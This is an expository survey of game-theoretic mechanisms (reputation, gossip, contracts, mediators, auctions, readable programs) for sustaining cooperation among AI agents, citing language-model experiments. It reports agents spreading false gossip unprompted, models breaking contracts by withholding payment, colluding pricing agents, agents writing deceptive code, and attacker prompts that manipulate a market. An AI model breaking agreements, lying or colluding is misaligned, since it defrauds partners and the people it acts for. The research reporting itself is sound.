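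Repeated play need not lead to cooperation. Suppose there is a 50% chance of another round after each one, and each agent believes that the other plays grim trigger with probability p and otherwise always defects. An agent that cooperates in the first round and then responds to what it has learned gets an average total of 6 against grim trigger and 1 against a constant defector, so its expected total is 5p + 1. An agent that defects from the start gets 5 against grim trigger and 2 against a constant defector, so its expected total is 3p + 2. It should therefore cooperate only if p is above 1/2.

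Two agents that both start with p at 60% will cooperate, see each other cooperate, and conclude that they are both playing grim trigger. Two that start at 40% will defect, see each other defect, and conclude that they are both constant defectors. All four agents update correctly and are right about their partners, but the first pair gets 3 per round and the second pair gets 1.

Kalai and Lehrer's condition on beliefs is also hard to meet, as Nachbar (1996) explains in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games*. In one of his examples, two agents each gain by choosing the same server as the other. Each believes that the other always chooses server 1, always chooses server 2, or tosses a coin. They choose different servers in the first round, then both switch and fail to match again. Each has now seen the other choose both servers and concludes that the other is tossing a coin,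 so both servers look equally good. They may go on choosing different servers forever, because neither considered that the other might be learning too.

Giving the agents broader beliefs does not solve this, because the best response to those beliefs is usually more complicated than any strategy they cover. Nachbar proves that in many games, impatient players whose beliefs treat the possible strategies even-handedly cannot be sure of both predicting well and responding optimally. He states the theorem for games without a dominant strategy, such as the stag hunt, so it doesn't cover the prisoner's dilemma. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) shows how to meet the condition for a very wide class of strategies, but its players must share a "reflective oracle", an idealised device that answers questions about programs that can themselves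 consult it.

*Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (Kang, 2026) extends the convergence result to language-model agents. Such agents do not reliably choose the best action, so the proof assumes that an agent picks one hypothesis about its opponent at random, favoring more likely ones, and responds to it. The agent's beliefs must still include the opponent's real strategy. In the experiments, the model chose its hypothesis from a fixed menu designed to meet this condition. Kang also shows that an agent that predicts and responds to only its opponent's next move ends up near an equilibrium of the single-round game, which in the prisoner's dilemma means defection, however accurate its predictions are.

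### Reputation and public gossip

In a large population, an agent may never meet the same partner twice, so its victims cannot punish it themselves. Other agents can punish it if it has a reputation, meaning that they have beliefs about how it will behave based on its past conduct. Under indirect reciprocity, agents help those who have helped others and refuse to help those who have not.

Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, tested whether language-model agents can sustain cooperation. They told every agent to be self-interested, far-sighted and rational, but did not tell it to cooperate. In the donation game, a donor can give up 1 unit to give a recipient 5. Nine agents meet in pairs and alternate between the two roles, and no pair meets twice. In the version with gossip, the recipient then chooses one of five tones, from praise to harsh criticism, and posts a message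 about the donor that everyone can read.

In a second game, five agents meet in pairs, and both agents in a pair decide at the same time whether to donate. This makes it a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 4, −1, 5 and 0.

When all agents can see what the others do, cooperation can be an equilibrium of the donation game if δ is at least the cost of helping divided by the benefit, here 1/5. (The prisoner's dilemma at the start of this section amounts to two simultaneous donations that cost 1 and are worth 3, so its threshold is 1/3.) Truthful gossip can replace direct observation. Without gossip, or with a known last round, self-interested agents should always defect.

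The table gives the percentage of decisions that were cooperative. The last four models are the ones Zhu and colleagues class as reasoning models.

| Model | Donation, no gossip | Donation, gossip | Donation, gossip, known end | Two-way, no gossip | Two-way, gossip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Chat | 0 | 94 | 0 | 0 | 68 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 36 | 99 | 96 | 91 | 95 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8 | 60 | 0 | 5 | 23 |
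| Llama 4 Maverick | 0 | 94 | 54 | 0 | 17 |
| Kimi-K2 | 0 | 73 | 0 | 0 | 70 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0 | 69 | 0 | 0 | 49 |
| o4-mini | 0 | 98 | 2 | 0 | 95 |

The reasoning models behaved much like the self-interested agents in the theory. They never cooperated without gossip, and almost never when they knew which round was the last. This makes the study a better test of self-interest than experiments in which models cooperate regardless of the incentives. GPT-4o Mini cooperated 96% of the time even when it knew which round was the last, so its cooperation is weak evidence about the effect of gossip.

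Gossip also worked in a simulated market with six sellers and six buyers, where high-quality products cost sellers more to make. When buyers could post reviews, sellers running DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner raised their share of high-quality products from 11% to 99%. But in an investment game, agents running Kimi-K2 invested nothing with or without gossip.

The games "without end" in fact stopped after 36 or 10 rounds, and in the donation game each agent was a donor only four times. Results varied between the five runs of each game, with a standard error of 24 percentage points for Qwen's 69%. The prompts also contained strong hints. Donors were told that the recipient's message would be permanent and visible to all future agents, and were asked whether deviating would raise their total payoff. *The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026) points out that cooperation in this study depends on social reasoning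 the models had already learned. The experiment therefore shows that capable models can use gossip, but not whether agents could discover its value from payoffs alone.

### Cheap new names

The agents in the gossip study kept the same names throughout. Outside an experiment, a software agent may be able to defect and come back under a new name. If others trust newcomers, it can get a payoff of 4 in every round of the prisoner's dilemma.

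One remedy is a period of probation, in which established agents defect against anyone new, so a newcomer gets 1 per round instead of 3. An agent that defects and then changes its name gains 1 immediately but loses 2 in each probation round that is played. One probation round deters this if 2δ is at least 1, so the chance δ of another round must be at least 1/2. Two rounds lower this threshold to about 37%, and longer periods bring it closer to the original 1/3. However, honest newcomers also lose 2 in each probation round.

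The alternative is to tie each name to something the agent's operator cannot easily replace, such as a registered company or a deposit. Honest newcomers can then start cooperating immediately, but somebody has to check the registration or hold the deposit.

### False gossip

A recipient in the donation game neither gains nor loses by lying about a donor it will never meet again, so even a slight rivalry could be enough to make it lie. Some agents posted false messages without being told to. One Gemini agent praised a donor for cooperating when the donor had defected, and one Qwen agent condemned a donor that had helped.

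Zhu and colleagues also added two attackers that always defected, praised each other and falsely accused everyone else. With most of the models, the ordinary agents still earned more than the attackers, because they compared the public messages with their own experience. An agent falsely accused of defecting knows that it cooperated, so it has good reason to doubt the accuser's other reports.

Cross-checking like this is less useful when there are many liars, or when liars tell the truth about everything their audience can check. A gossip system can also keep a record for each reporter and give less weight to reporters whom several independent witnesses contradict. Imperfect gossip can still be useful. *The Reciprocity Gradient* cites a 2007 experiment in which people used third-party reports to decide whom to help even when the reports were unreliable.

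Single positive or negative marks would be easier to add up than full messages, but cooperation fell sharply when agents could send only a 1 or a 0 and had no agreed meaning for the two. Several models still cooperated less than with full messages even after the researchers told them what 1 and 0 meant.

### Mistakes and deserved refusals

A player using grim trigger stops cooperating for good once the other player defects, even by accident. If one action in ten goes wrong, as in Tirapongprasert and colleagues' noisy prisoner's dilemma, at least one of the two players has an accident in 19% of rounds. Two players using grim trigger can therefore expect their first accident around the fifth round, after which they will never cooperate again.

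A more forgiving agent responds to defection by defecting for a fixed number of rounds and then cooperating again. The arithmetic is the same as for probation. Punishing for one round deters deliberate defection only if the chance of another round is at least 1/2, compared with 1/3 for permanent punishment, and frequent accidents raise both thresholds. Agents can also explain themselves, which helped the neutral agents in that experiment recover from accidents.

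Gossip can also make a deserved refusal look like a defection. In the strategy Zhu and colleagues use to prove that gossip can support cooperation, donors refuse anyone with a reported defection, and recipients truthfully report every refusal. A donor that punishes a known defector then gets a bad reputation itself, so it would do better to help the defector. The remedy is to judge a refusal by the reputation of the agent refused, as some older models of indirect reciprocity do. Reports then have to include whom a donor refused and why, which is easier in sentences than in scores.

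### A reputation earned by an earlier version

An operator can replace the model behind an agent and keep the agent's name, so the new model inherits the old one's reputation. In the donation game with gossip and a known end, OpenAI's GPT-4o Mini cooperated 96% of the time, while OpenAI's o4-mini cooperated 2% of the time. Partners that relied on GPT-4o Mini's record would badly misjudge o4-mini.

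Suppose an agent is 95% sure that its partner will cooperate in the stag hunt, and then learns that the partner has switched to a new model. The agent thinks the new version has an 80% chance of behaving like the old one, and a 50% chance of cooperating if it doesn't. Its confidence that the partner will cooperate falls to 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.5, or 86%. That is just below the 7/8 (87.5%) that cooperation requires, so the agent should play safe, even though the new version has never failed to cooperate.

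Keeping a separate record for each version makes the information more accurate, but it can weaken the incentive to cooperate. If a version's record ends when its operator replaces it, an agent that cares only about its own payoffs faces a known last round. An operator that stays in business has longer to benefit from a good reputation, so it makes sense to record each version's conduct separately but hold the operator responsible for all of them. The operator then has a reason to test a new model before releasing it under a trusted name.

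Even so, an operator could build trust with an honest version and then switch to one that exploits that trust, much as the self-interested player in Kreps and colleagues' model imitates tit-for-tat until near the end of the game. Putting each new version on probation would limit the damage. But it would also penalize honest updates and give operators a reason to hide them, so partners would need a way to check which version they are dealing with.

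## Contracts, mediators and rules that reward honesty

Reputation gives an agent a reason to cooperate only while it has future dealings to protect. An enforceable contract can give an agent a reason even in a single meeting, because someone outside the game penalizes breaches.

### A penalty for defecting

Suppose the two players in the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 3, 0, 4 and 1 sign a contract to cooperate, and an enforcer takes 2 from anyone who defects.

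| With a penalty of 2 | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| Defect | 2, 0 | −1, −1 |

With the contract, cooperating gives 3 and defecting gives 2 if the other player cooperates, and they give 0 and −1 if the other player defects. Without the contract, defecting was better by 1 in both cases, so any penalty above 1 makes cooperation best whatever the other player does. Giving up the tempting option leaves both players better off, since each gets 3 instead of 1 and neither pays the penalty.

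Alternatively, the defector could pay the 2 to the other player. The enforcer then keeps none of the money, so it has less reason to convict the innocent. With this rule, a lone defector and its victim get 2 each, two defectors get 1 each because their payments cancel out, and cooperating is still better by 1.

Enforcers also make mistakes. Let q be the probability that a defector has to pay, and f the probability that a cooperator has to pay by mistake. Cooperation is then the best choice if

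penalty > 1 / (q − f).

If q is 50% and f is 10%, the penalty must be above 2.5. If the verdicts don't depend on what the agents did, q equals f and no penalty is large enough.

### Who judges the breach

In *Guardrails Between Agents*, Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026) studied enforcement in a simulated town. Ten agents running the Grok model could work, talk and vote, but they could also punch, intimidate and rob each other or set fire to buildings. Two of the researchers had designed the record-keeping protocol that the study tested, though the team registered its hypotheses in advance and reported every run.

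In one experiment, victims could report a crime from anywhere in the town. With a signed record of every action, 92% of reports were proved, compared with 42% when proof depended on witnesses. Agents also committed fewer crimes with the record in four of five pairs of runs. But sanctions did not change the behaviour of the main offender, an agent called Anchor, which typically committed another crime within about an hour of game time. Anchor was instructed in its profile to "manufacture productive conflict", so it may not have minded being reported. The penalty in the table above is in units of utility, but a fine deters an agent only if the agent cares about what it loses.

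In another experiment, the agents belonged to three organisations, one of which hosted the service that judged everyone's actions. With an honest host there were no crimes. A dishonest host let through 71 crimes by its own agents, upheld none of the 42 complaints against them (q = 0), and upheld all 55 of its own false reports against innocent agents (f = 1).

Hyland-Wood and colleagues then replaced the host with a shared record. Every organisation checked each action for itself and refused any that broke the rules. The same attempts to cheat led to no crimes and no false convictions in ten runs. However, the agents had no way to attack the protocol itself. They also did little to protect themselves from the dishonest host, since they kept filing reports and never proposed expelling its agents.

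Agents could instead punish each other, but only the punisher gives something up while everyone benefits, so a self-interested agent would rather leave it to others. People often punish anyway. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) cites experiments in which the chance to punish raised people's final contributions to a shared fund by about twelve tokens. It found no such gain among language-model agents of any size it tested.

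### What contracts leave out

A contract is incomplete if it leaves open what the parties must do in some situations. In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol negotiate catering contracts. The customer and supplier agreed on prices, deliveries and payments for the coming weeks, when ingredient prices could change and food could spoil. About 15% of the contracts left at least one party worse off than if there had been no deal. The models added clauses for foreseeable problems, such as a late delivery, only when the researchers prompted them to.

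Nobody enforced these contracts. In a separate test, the researchers gave the models ready-made contracts and paired them with a program that kept its side until the model broke the agreement. The models broke it first in 16% to 90% of games, depending on the model and its role. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest rate when it played the customer, and typically withheld the final payment once it had all the goods. Making the contracts easier to fulfil did not reduce the breaches. Forbidding the models to break a contract first, or telling them about future dealings, cut the rate to between 2.8% and 13.1% but also lowered their profits.

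Escrow would remove the customer's opportunity to withhold the last payment. The customer deposits the full price with a third party at the start, and the third party pays the supplier on delivery. This works if the third party can tell whether the supplier has delivered what it promised. Suppose a software supplier can save 10 by skipping its tests, and the resulting flaw has a 40% chance of showing up within a month. The third party can hold back part of the price for that month and return it to the customer if a flaw appears. The amount held back must exceed 10/0.4, or 25, to make testing worthwhile, and no amount is enough if the flaw would never show up.

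The form of a contract matters too. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026), two agents cross a board of red and blue squares, paying a chip of the matching colour for each step. One starts with red chips and the other with blue. Each can promise to pay for some of the other's steps, but without a contract it can break that promise. Across six models, agents failed to keep 32% of these promises, from 1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94% for Qwen-3-30B.

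Without a contract, both agents reached the goal in 61% of games on boards where each needed two chips from the other. The rate rose to 79% when software automatically carried out the agreed payments. It fell to 46% when the contract was the agents' conversation and another language model judged which steps it covered. Both kinds of contract covered about 2.6 steps per game, although the agents needed four. Agents with contracts in code usually made further deals to cover the rest, while those with contracts in ordinary language proposed half as many, often because they believed the contract already covered what they needed.

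### Handing the move to a mediator

A mediator is a third party that can act for agents who choose to delegate their move to it. Suppose a mediator in the prisoner's dilemma publishes the following rule. If both agents delegate, it cooperates for both of them, and if only one delegates, it defects for that one. These are the payoffs to one agent:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects | Other delegates |
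|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Defect | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Delegate | 4 | 1 | 3 |

Delegating gives an agent the same payoff as defecting if the other agent acts for itself, and 2 more if the other also delegates. Delegating is therefore never the worse choice, so an agent can delegate without trusting its partner, though it must trust the mediator to follow the rule. *Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) adds that agents must not be able to pretend to delegate and then act for themselves. Nobody needs to detect breaches or collect fines, because an agent that has delegated can no longer act for itself.

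Choosing the mediator's rule is harder in larger groups. For the ten agents that share a software tool, each contribution takes 5 units of effort and gives every agent 1 unit of benefit. If the mediator contributes for the agents only when all ten delegate, each gets 5, but a single refusal leaves everyone with 0. The mediator might instead contribute when only nine delegate. The agent that stays out then gets 9 while the others get 4 each, so every agent would like to be the one that stays out.

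*Improving Social Welfare While Preserving Autonomy via a Pareto Mediator* (2021) shows how a harsh rule can do harm. In its restaurant game, a mediator punishes a diner who books alone by sending everyone else to the same restaurant, which makes the evening worse for them too. The paper proposes a mediator that never makes a delegating agent worse off. With the shared tool, this mediator would still let nine agents contribute while the tenth rides free.

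### Contracts and mediators in tests

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared contracts and mediators using six models, each told to maximise its own points. The agents proposed contracts or mediators, voted on the proposals, and then decided whether to accept the winning one. Without these arrangements, most of the models nearly always defected, so a general tendency to cooperate cannot explain the cooperation that followed. Across four games, contracts raised average payoffs 80% of the way from the level under universal defection to the level under universal cooperation, and mediators raised them 70% of the way. Repeated play reached 59%, and reputation at most 32%. Software applied every contract and mediator without error, which no real enforcer could guarantee.

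*Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (Ng and Shen, 2026) tested trade among 18 agents running DeepSeek-V3. Each agent made one of three goods and needed the other two, and either side of a trade could take the other's goods and deliver nothing. Ng and Shen gradually added programs that always cheated, until these made up 16 of the 34 traders.

| Test | Measure | Neither | Contract | Mediator |
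|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tewolde and colleagues, prisoner's dilemma | Average payoff (1 if all defect, 2 if all cooperate) | 1.10 | 1.84 | 1.83 |
| Wyse and colleagues, each needs the other | Games in which both finish | 61% | 79% in code, 46% in ordinary language | not tested |
| Ng and Shen, market | Honest agents' average total utility | 1,209 | 1,130 | 1,556 |

Contracts did worse than plain talk in the market, although breaking one meant paying a penalty of 6, twice the value of a unit of goods. Agents rejected or ignored 30% of the contracts they were offered and broke 21% of those that came due. With contracts, they completed 2,717 trades, compared with 12,563 when they could only talk. Using the mediator took one step and was free. Letting agents pay to punish each other gave the worst result, 685, perhaps partly because each unit spent on punishment destroyed three more. Ng and Shen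 ran each condition only once, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

They then replaced the simple cheats with language models and looked for instructions that would break the market. The most damaging attempt lowered honest agents' utility by 13%. The attackers mentioned real trades, then added an uncheckable claim that a partner was saving its best offers for someone else. Honest agents then traded less with each other, and the mediator couldn't prevent this because it could only guarantee that both sides of a trade delivered.

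### An auction in which honesty pays

Mechanism design starts from the result a designer wants and looks for rules under which self-interested agents will produce it. Designers can also use it to allocate things other than goods. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020), for example, mentions auctions that assign robots collision-free routes.

In the auction that William Vickrey analysed in 1961, each agent submits one sealed bid. The highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Suppose an hour on a shared machine is worth 10 to agent A. The table shows what A gains from three possible bids.

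| Highest rival bid | A bids 6 | A bids 10 | A bids 13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 8 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 12 | 0 | 0 | −2 |

The honest bid of 10 is at least as good as the others in every row. A's bid affects only whether it wins, because the rival's bid sets the price. Bidding less than 10 can only make A miss an hour it could have bought for less than 10, and bidding more can only make it pay more than 10. A therefore doesn't need to guess its rivals' bids. If the winner had to pay its own bid, A would gain nothing by bidding 10 and would have to work out how far below 10 it could safely bid.

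Honest bidding is best for each agent acting alone, but a group can do better by colluding. Suppose the hour is worth 8 to B and 4 to C. If everyone is honest, A pays 8 and gains 2. If B agrees to stay out, A pays 4 and gains 6, and it can give B 2 of that. B gains nothing by breaking the agreement, because to win it would have to pay 10 for something worth 8 to it. The seller loses 4. A minimum price of 7 would limit the loss to 1. Making the winner pay its own bid would also weaken the agreement, because A would then bid just over 4, and B could win with a bid of 5.

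Collusion is a practical concern with language models. Hyland-Wood and colleagues cite an Anthropic study in which pricing agents colluded. The auctioneer could also cheat, for example by inventing a bid of 9.9 to raise the price A pays, so bidders need some way to verify the bids afterwards.

### Hidden and invented tasks

Jeffrey Rosenschein, who named and rejected the benevolent agent assumption in 1985, later applied mechanism design to negotiation between software agents. In *Rules of Encounter* (1994), he and Gilad Zlotkin studied agents that can save effort by exchanging tasks but may lie about which tasks they have.

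Suppose two delivery robots share a depot, and each has a parcel for a house 3 km to the west and another for a house 1 km to the east. Alone, each would drive 8 km. They agree to divide the work so that the product of the distances they save is as large as possible, and to break ties with a coin toss. One robot then goes west and drives 6 km, while the other goes east and drives 2 km, so each drives 4 km on average.

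Suppose the first robot hides its eastern parcel. It then seems to need to drive only 6 km if it works alone, so going west would save it nothing. The rule therefore always sends it east, where it also secretly delivers the hidden parcel, and it drives only 2 km. It can get the same result by inventing a parcel for a house 4 km to the east. The rule then gives it all the eastern deliveries, and it turns back after the first house.

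A different rule removes both gains. A lottery picks one robot to make all the deliveries, with odds that maximize the product of the robots' expected savings.

| What the first robot declares | Its average distance if they divide the work | Its average distance with the lottery |
|---|---|---|
| The truth | 4 km | 4 km |
| One parcel too few | 2 km | 4.25 km |
| One parcel too many | 2 km | 5.7 km |

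Hiding the parcel lowers the robot's chance of doing all the work from 1/2 to 3/8. But in the other 5/8 of cases it has to make a separate trip for the hidden parcel, so it drives 3/8 × 8 + 5/8 × 2 = 4.25 km on average. Inventing a parcel raises the robot's chance of doing all the work to 5/7, and if the other robot gets the job, it will ask for the invented parcel.

Rosenschein and Zlotkin showed that such lotteries remove the gain from hiding tasks whenever doing two sets of tasks together takes no more effort than doing them separately. Preventing agents from inventing tasks can require a further measure, such as a penalty for an agent that cannot produce the task when asked. A lottery also removes the gain from creating a real but pointless task, such as delivering a letter the agent writes on the spot, if the effort added by an extra task never rises as an agent's set of tasks grows.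 This condition holds for deliveries along roads that branch but never rejoin, but it can fail on a road network with loops.

Agents can also manipulate a debate. Parsons, Wooldridge and Amgoud (2003), in *On the Outcomes of Formal Inter-agent Dialogues*, examined how far the result of an exchange of arguments depends on tactics rather than on what the agents know. A robot might argue that a bridge is closed because the keeper put up a notice, without mentioning that the notice is a week old. Its partner accepts the argument, but would have rejected it if it had known the notice's age. Parsons and colleagues argue that a protocol open to tactics violates the principles of mechanism design, and look for ways to stop tactics from affecting the outcome. Requiring both agents to reveal everything they know would prevent misleading omissions, but this would be difficult to enforce because an outsider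 usually can't see what an agent knows.

### Identity, records and deposits

To penalise an agent, an enforcer has to know which agent acted and who is responsible for it. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, distinguishes three settings: one organisation governs all the agents, several organisations share an environment under agreed rules, or agents meet on the open internet with no central authority. A company can change or shut down its own agents in the first setting, but in the others it increasingly depends on shared rules and public infrastructure. The report lists standards for agent identity among the remaining gaps.

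Records are useful only if somebody acts on them. When Hyland-Wood and colleagues had every action signed but enforced no rules, the town was no more stable than without signatures. A log also records which message an agent sent, but not whether the message was misleading.

Fining a program has little effect if its operator can delete it and restart it under another name. The penalty has to fall on a person or company that can pay, either through legal liability or through a deposit made in advance. A deposit works even if the courts in the operator's country cannot help, but it has to be as large as the penalty. In the prisoner's dilemma with q at 50% and f at 10%, the deposit must exceed 2.5 to protect a gain of 2 from cooperating. An honest operator's money is tied up until the deposit is returned, and the operator loses one deposit in ten by mistake, which costs it more than 0.25 on average.

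### Why a powerful agent would accept the rules

A self-interested agent will accept rules voluntarily only if it expects to do at least as well with them as without them. On some of the boards that Wyse and colleagues used, the red player could reach the goal alone while the blue player needed help. Contracts in code raised blue's average reward by 68% but made no significant difference to red's, so red had little reason to sign. Another type of contract let players promise each other some of their points. When red made take-it-or-leave-it offers, blue promised red an average of 7.4 points more than red promised blue. A stronger agent may therefore join if the weaker one gives it some of the reward, which makes the result less equal.

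An agent that could win by force will expect compensation for not fighting. The Effective Altruism Foundation describes work by Mark Fey and Kristopher Ramsay on bargaining between rivals that do not know each other's strength. Suppose two agents want a prize worth 10, and each may privately have reason to expect a 70% chance of winning a fight. If fighting reduces each agent's payoff by c, a strong agent will accept no less than 7 − c. A weak agent can pretend to be strong, so a settlement that always prevents a fight must offer both agents that much. The two shares add up to 14 − 2c, which exceeds the prize if c is below 2. In that case, no voluntary agreement can rule out a fight.

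The ability to make binding commitments can also make a conflict worse. The foundation points out that a threat becomes credible when an agent has made itself unable to back down. An enforcer that upholds every signed commitment would also uphold threats, so it needs rules about which commitments to accept.

Rivals may be able to disarm in steps when no one can enforce an agreement between them. Conitzer and Oesterheld describe agents that take turns giving up options, each checking that the other has done so before taking its own next step. The steps must be arranged so that neither agent ever gains by stopping, which is not always possible.

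Even an agent that signs a contract willingly may become more powerful before it has to keep its promise. If by then it can take over the shared record or the mediator, or move its assets out of reach, the penalty no longer deters it. Its partners therefore have to consider how powerful it will be when the promise is due, not only when it signs.

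## Agents that can read or predict each other

A penalty deters an agent only while somebody can impose it. A software agent can also make a promise credible by showing its partner the instructions that will choose its action, which people cannot do. The partner can then base its own action on those instructions, without having to rely on the agent's words or past conduct.

### Programs that compare their texts

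In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz analysed games in which players submit programs to act for them, and each program receives the other's source code before it chooses. A program equilibrium is a pair of programs such that neither player could do better by submitting a different program.

Take the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 3, 0, 4 and 1, and suppose both players submit this program:

1. Compare the other program's text with this one.
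2. If they are identical, cooperate.
3. Otherwise, defect.

The texts match, so both programs cooperate and each player gets 3. If one player submits anything else, such as a program that always defects, the texts no longer match, so the other program defects and the player who switched gets at most 1. Neither player has a reason to switch, even though they meet only once and nobody fines defectors. Unlike in the ordinary game, a player who switches also changes its partner's action.

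Two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium, so readable programs make cooperation possible but don't guarantee it.

The cooperative equilibrium is also fragile. An extra space or a renamed variable makes the programs' texts differ, so they defect against each other even if they are otherwise identical. Conitzer and Oesterheld point out that programs managing two charitable funds might need different code because each fund supports different causes.

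### Cooperation by proof

A more robust program responds to what the other program does, regardless of how that program is written. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) analyse a program that defects unless it can prove, in at most k symbols, that its partner will cooperate with it. Its proof system is sound (it proves only true statements), so the program never cooperates with a partner that defects against it.

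When this program plays against a copy of itself, each cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other cooperates. Critch, Dennis and Russell showed in 2022 that both searches succeed if k is large enough, even though they seem circular. Their proof uses a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955.

According to Löb's theorem, if a system can prove "if P has a proof, then P is true", it can prove P. Let P be the statement that the program cooperates with its copy. Leaving aside the limit on length, the argument runs as follows:

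1. Logicians can construct a sentence S that means "if S has a proof, then P is true".
2. Suppose S has a proof. The system can check that proof, so it can also prove that S has one. Combining this with S itself, it can prove P.
3. So if S has a proof, P has a proof.
4. The program cooperates when it finds a proof of P. So if P has a proof, P is true.
5. Steps 3 and 4 together give "if S has a proof, then P is true". That is S, so the system has now proved S.
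6. Since S has a proof, P is true, and these steps amount to a proof of P.

Both programs find this proof and cooperate. In the full version, the proof has to fit within k symbols, so k must be large. Duclaux and colleagues checked it in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step.

A program's default action when it finds no proof can strongly affect its payoff. A lenient program cooperates unless it can prove that its partner will defect, while a strict one defects unless it can prove that its partner will cooperate. Duclaux and colleagues proved that when the two meet, the strict program exploits the lenient one, defecting and getting 4 while the lenient one cooperates and gets 0. Swapping the words "cooperate" and "defect" turns each program into the other and any valid proof into another of the same length, so the two searches either both succeed or both fail. If both succeeded,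 the lenient program would defect even though the strict one had proved that it would cooperate, which is impossible in a sound proof system. Both searches therefore fail, and each program takes its default action.

In practice, proving things about arbitrary code is very hard, especially if an opponent wrote it. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) describes a 2013 tournament in which programs received each other's source code. The top three programs ignored the code and played at random.

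### Cooperation by simulation

A program could instead simulate its partner's program to see how it acts. But if both programs do this, each simulation starts another and neither program finishes. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) proposes a program that avoids this problem. With a small probability ε, such as 1%, it cooperates without running a simulation. Otherwise, it simulates how its partner acts against it and copies that action.

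When two of these programs meet, each simulation in the chain has a 1% chance of cooperating outright, which ends the chain after about 100 steps on average. Each earlier program then copies the move of the one it simulated, so both players cooperate.

Suppose a partner cooperates with probability c against this program. The program then cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)c, and the partner's average payoff is

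3 × [ε + (1 − ε)c] + (1 − c) = 1 + 3ε + (2 − 3ε)c.

The partner's expected payoff rises with c as long as ε is below 2/3. When ε is 1%, a partner that always defects gets 1.03 and one that always cooperates gets 3.

Oesterheld compares the program to tit-for-tat, with simulated rounds in place of real ones. The approach also works despite trivial differences in the programs' text, because simulation treats programs alike if they act alike, as Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer note in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*. But a hundred nested runs would take a lot of computing if each agent were a large language model, and the method fails if the partner can tell a simulation from the real game.

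### Language models as authors and readers

In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) began by testing whether models can read strategic code. They showed twelve models 239 programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each program would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when they removed comments and telling class names, and 84% when they scrambled every name. Models did worse on programs that make random choices.

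In one experiment, agents running the model Kimi K2 wrote programs to play against each other. In each of ten stages, an agent saw its opponent's previous program and wrote a new one, which could read the opponent's current code as it played ten rounds. Some agents were told only to maximise their payoff, some were also told to avoid deception, and others were told to deceive where it helped. Only the last group often wrote code mainly to mislead, but those agents did not do much better than their opponents.

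The programs read their opponents' code most in the first stage. In later stages the agents relied on what had happened earlier, and in the prisoner's dilemma they settled on simple variants of tit-for-tat. Much of the cooperation may therefore have come from repeated play, which does not require reading code.

Glass removed both the repetition and the code. His strategies are short documents in English. In each round, Claude Opus 4.6 applies one player's document to the recipient's to decide whether the player splits 60 units equally or keeps them all. Utility grows more slowly than the amount received, so the recipient of a share gains about five times as much utility as the giver loses. Each of the nine strategies played against every strategy, including itself, in both roles.

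| Strategy | Rule | Total utility |
|---|---|---|
| Mirror | Share only with those who would share with this strategy | 59.1 |
| Coalition | Share with cooperators, but not with those who share with everyone | 59.0 |
| Chivalry | Treat others as they would treat someone who always shares | 57.7 |
| Generous | Always share | 48.1 |
| Selfish | Always take | 40.4 |

When two Mirror strategies meet, sharing and taking are both consistent with their rules. Löb's theorem resolves the same circularity for programs that search for proofs, but nothing in the documents resolves it here. Claude chose sharing, and a less trusting reader might have chosen taking. Two other models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, agreed with at least 78 of Claude's 81 decisions.

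Selfish did badly partly because only one of its eight rivals always shared, so there were few rivals it could exploit. The referee also applied every document faithfully, so no player could publish one strategy and follow another.

### Playing against a near-copy

Two agents that cannot read each other may still know that they are alike, for example because they run the same model. An agent in a prisoner's dilemma with a near-copy has to decide whether its own choice is evidence of what the copy will do.

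Evidential decision theory treats an agent's own choice as evidence about what its copy will choose. The agent compares its expected payoff given that it cooperates with its expected payoff given that it defects. Each agent gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 4 and a lone cooperator gets 0. If the copy makes the same choice with probability s, cooperating yields 3s on average and defecting yields 4 − 3s, so cooperating is better when s is above 2/3. At 95%, cooperating yields 2.85 and defecting yields 1.15.

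Causal decision theory counts only what the agent's action causes. The agent cannot affect the copy's choice, so the probability p that the copy cooperates is the same whether the agent cooperates or defects. Defecting is then better by 1, as before.

Philosophers know this dispute from Newcomb's problem, which the Effective Altruism Foundation's *Foundations of rational agency* describes. A player can take a closed box, or take it together with a clear box containing $1,000. A very reliable predictor has already put $1 million in the closed box if it predicted that the player would take only that box, and has left it empty otherwise. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, players who take only the closed box get $990,000 on average, and those who take both get $11,000. But the money is already in place, so whatever the closed box holds, taking both boxes yields $1,000 more. David Lewis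 argued in 1979 that a prisoner's dilemma between agents who reason very similarly is the same problem.

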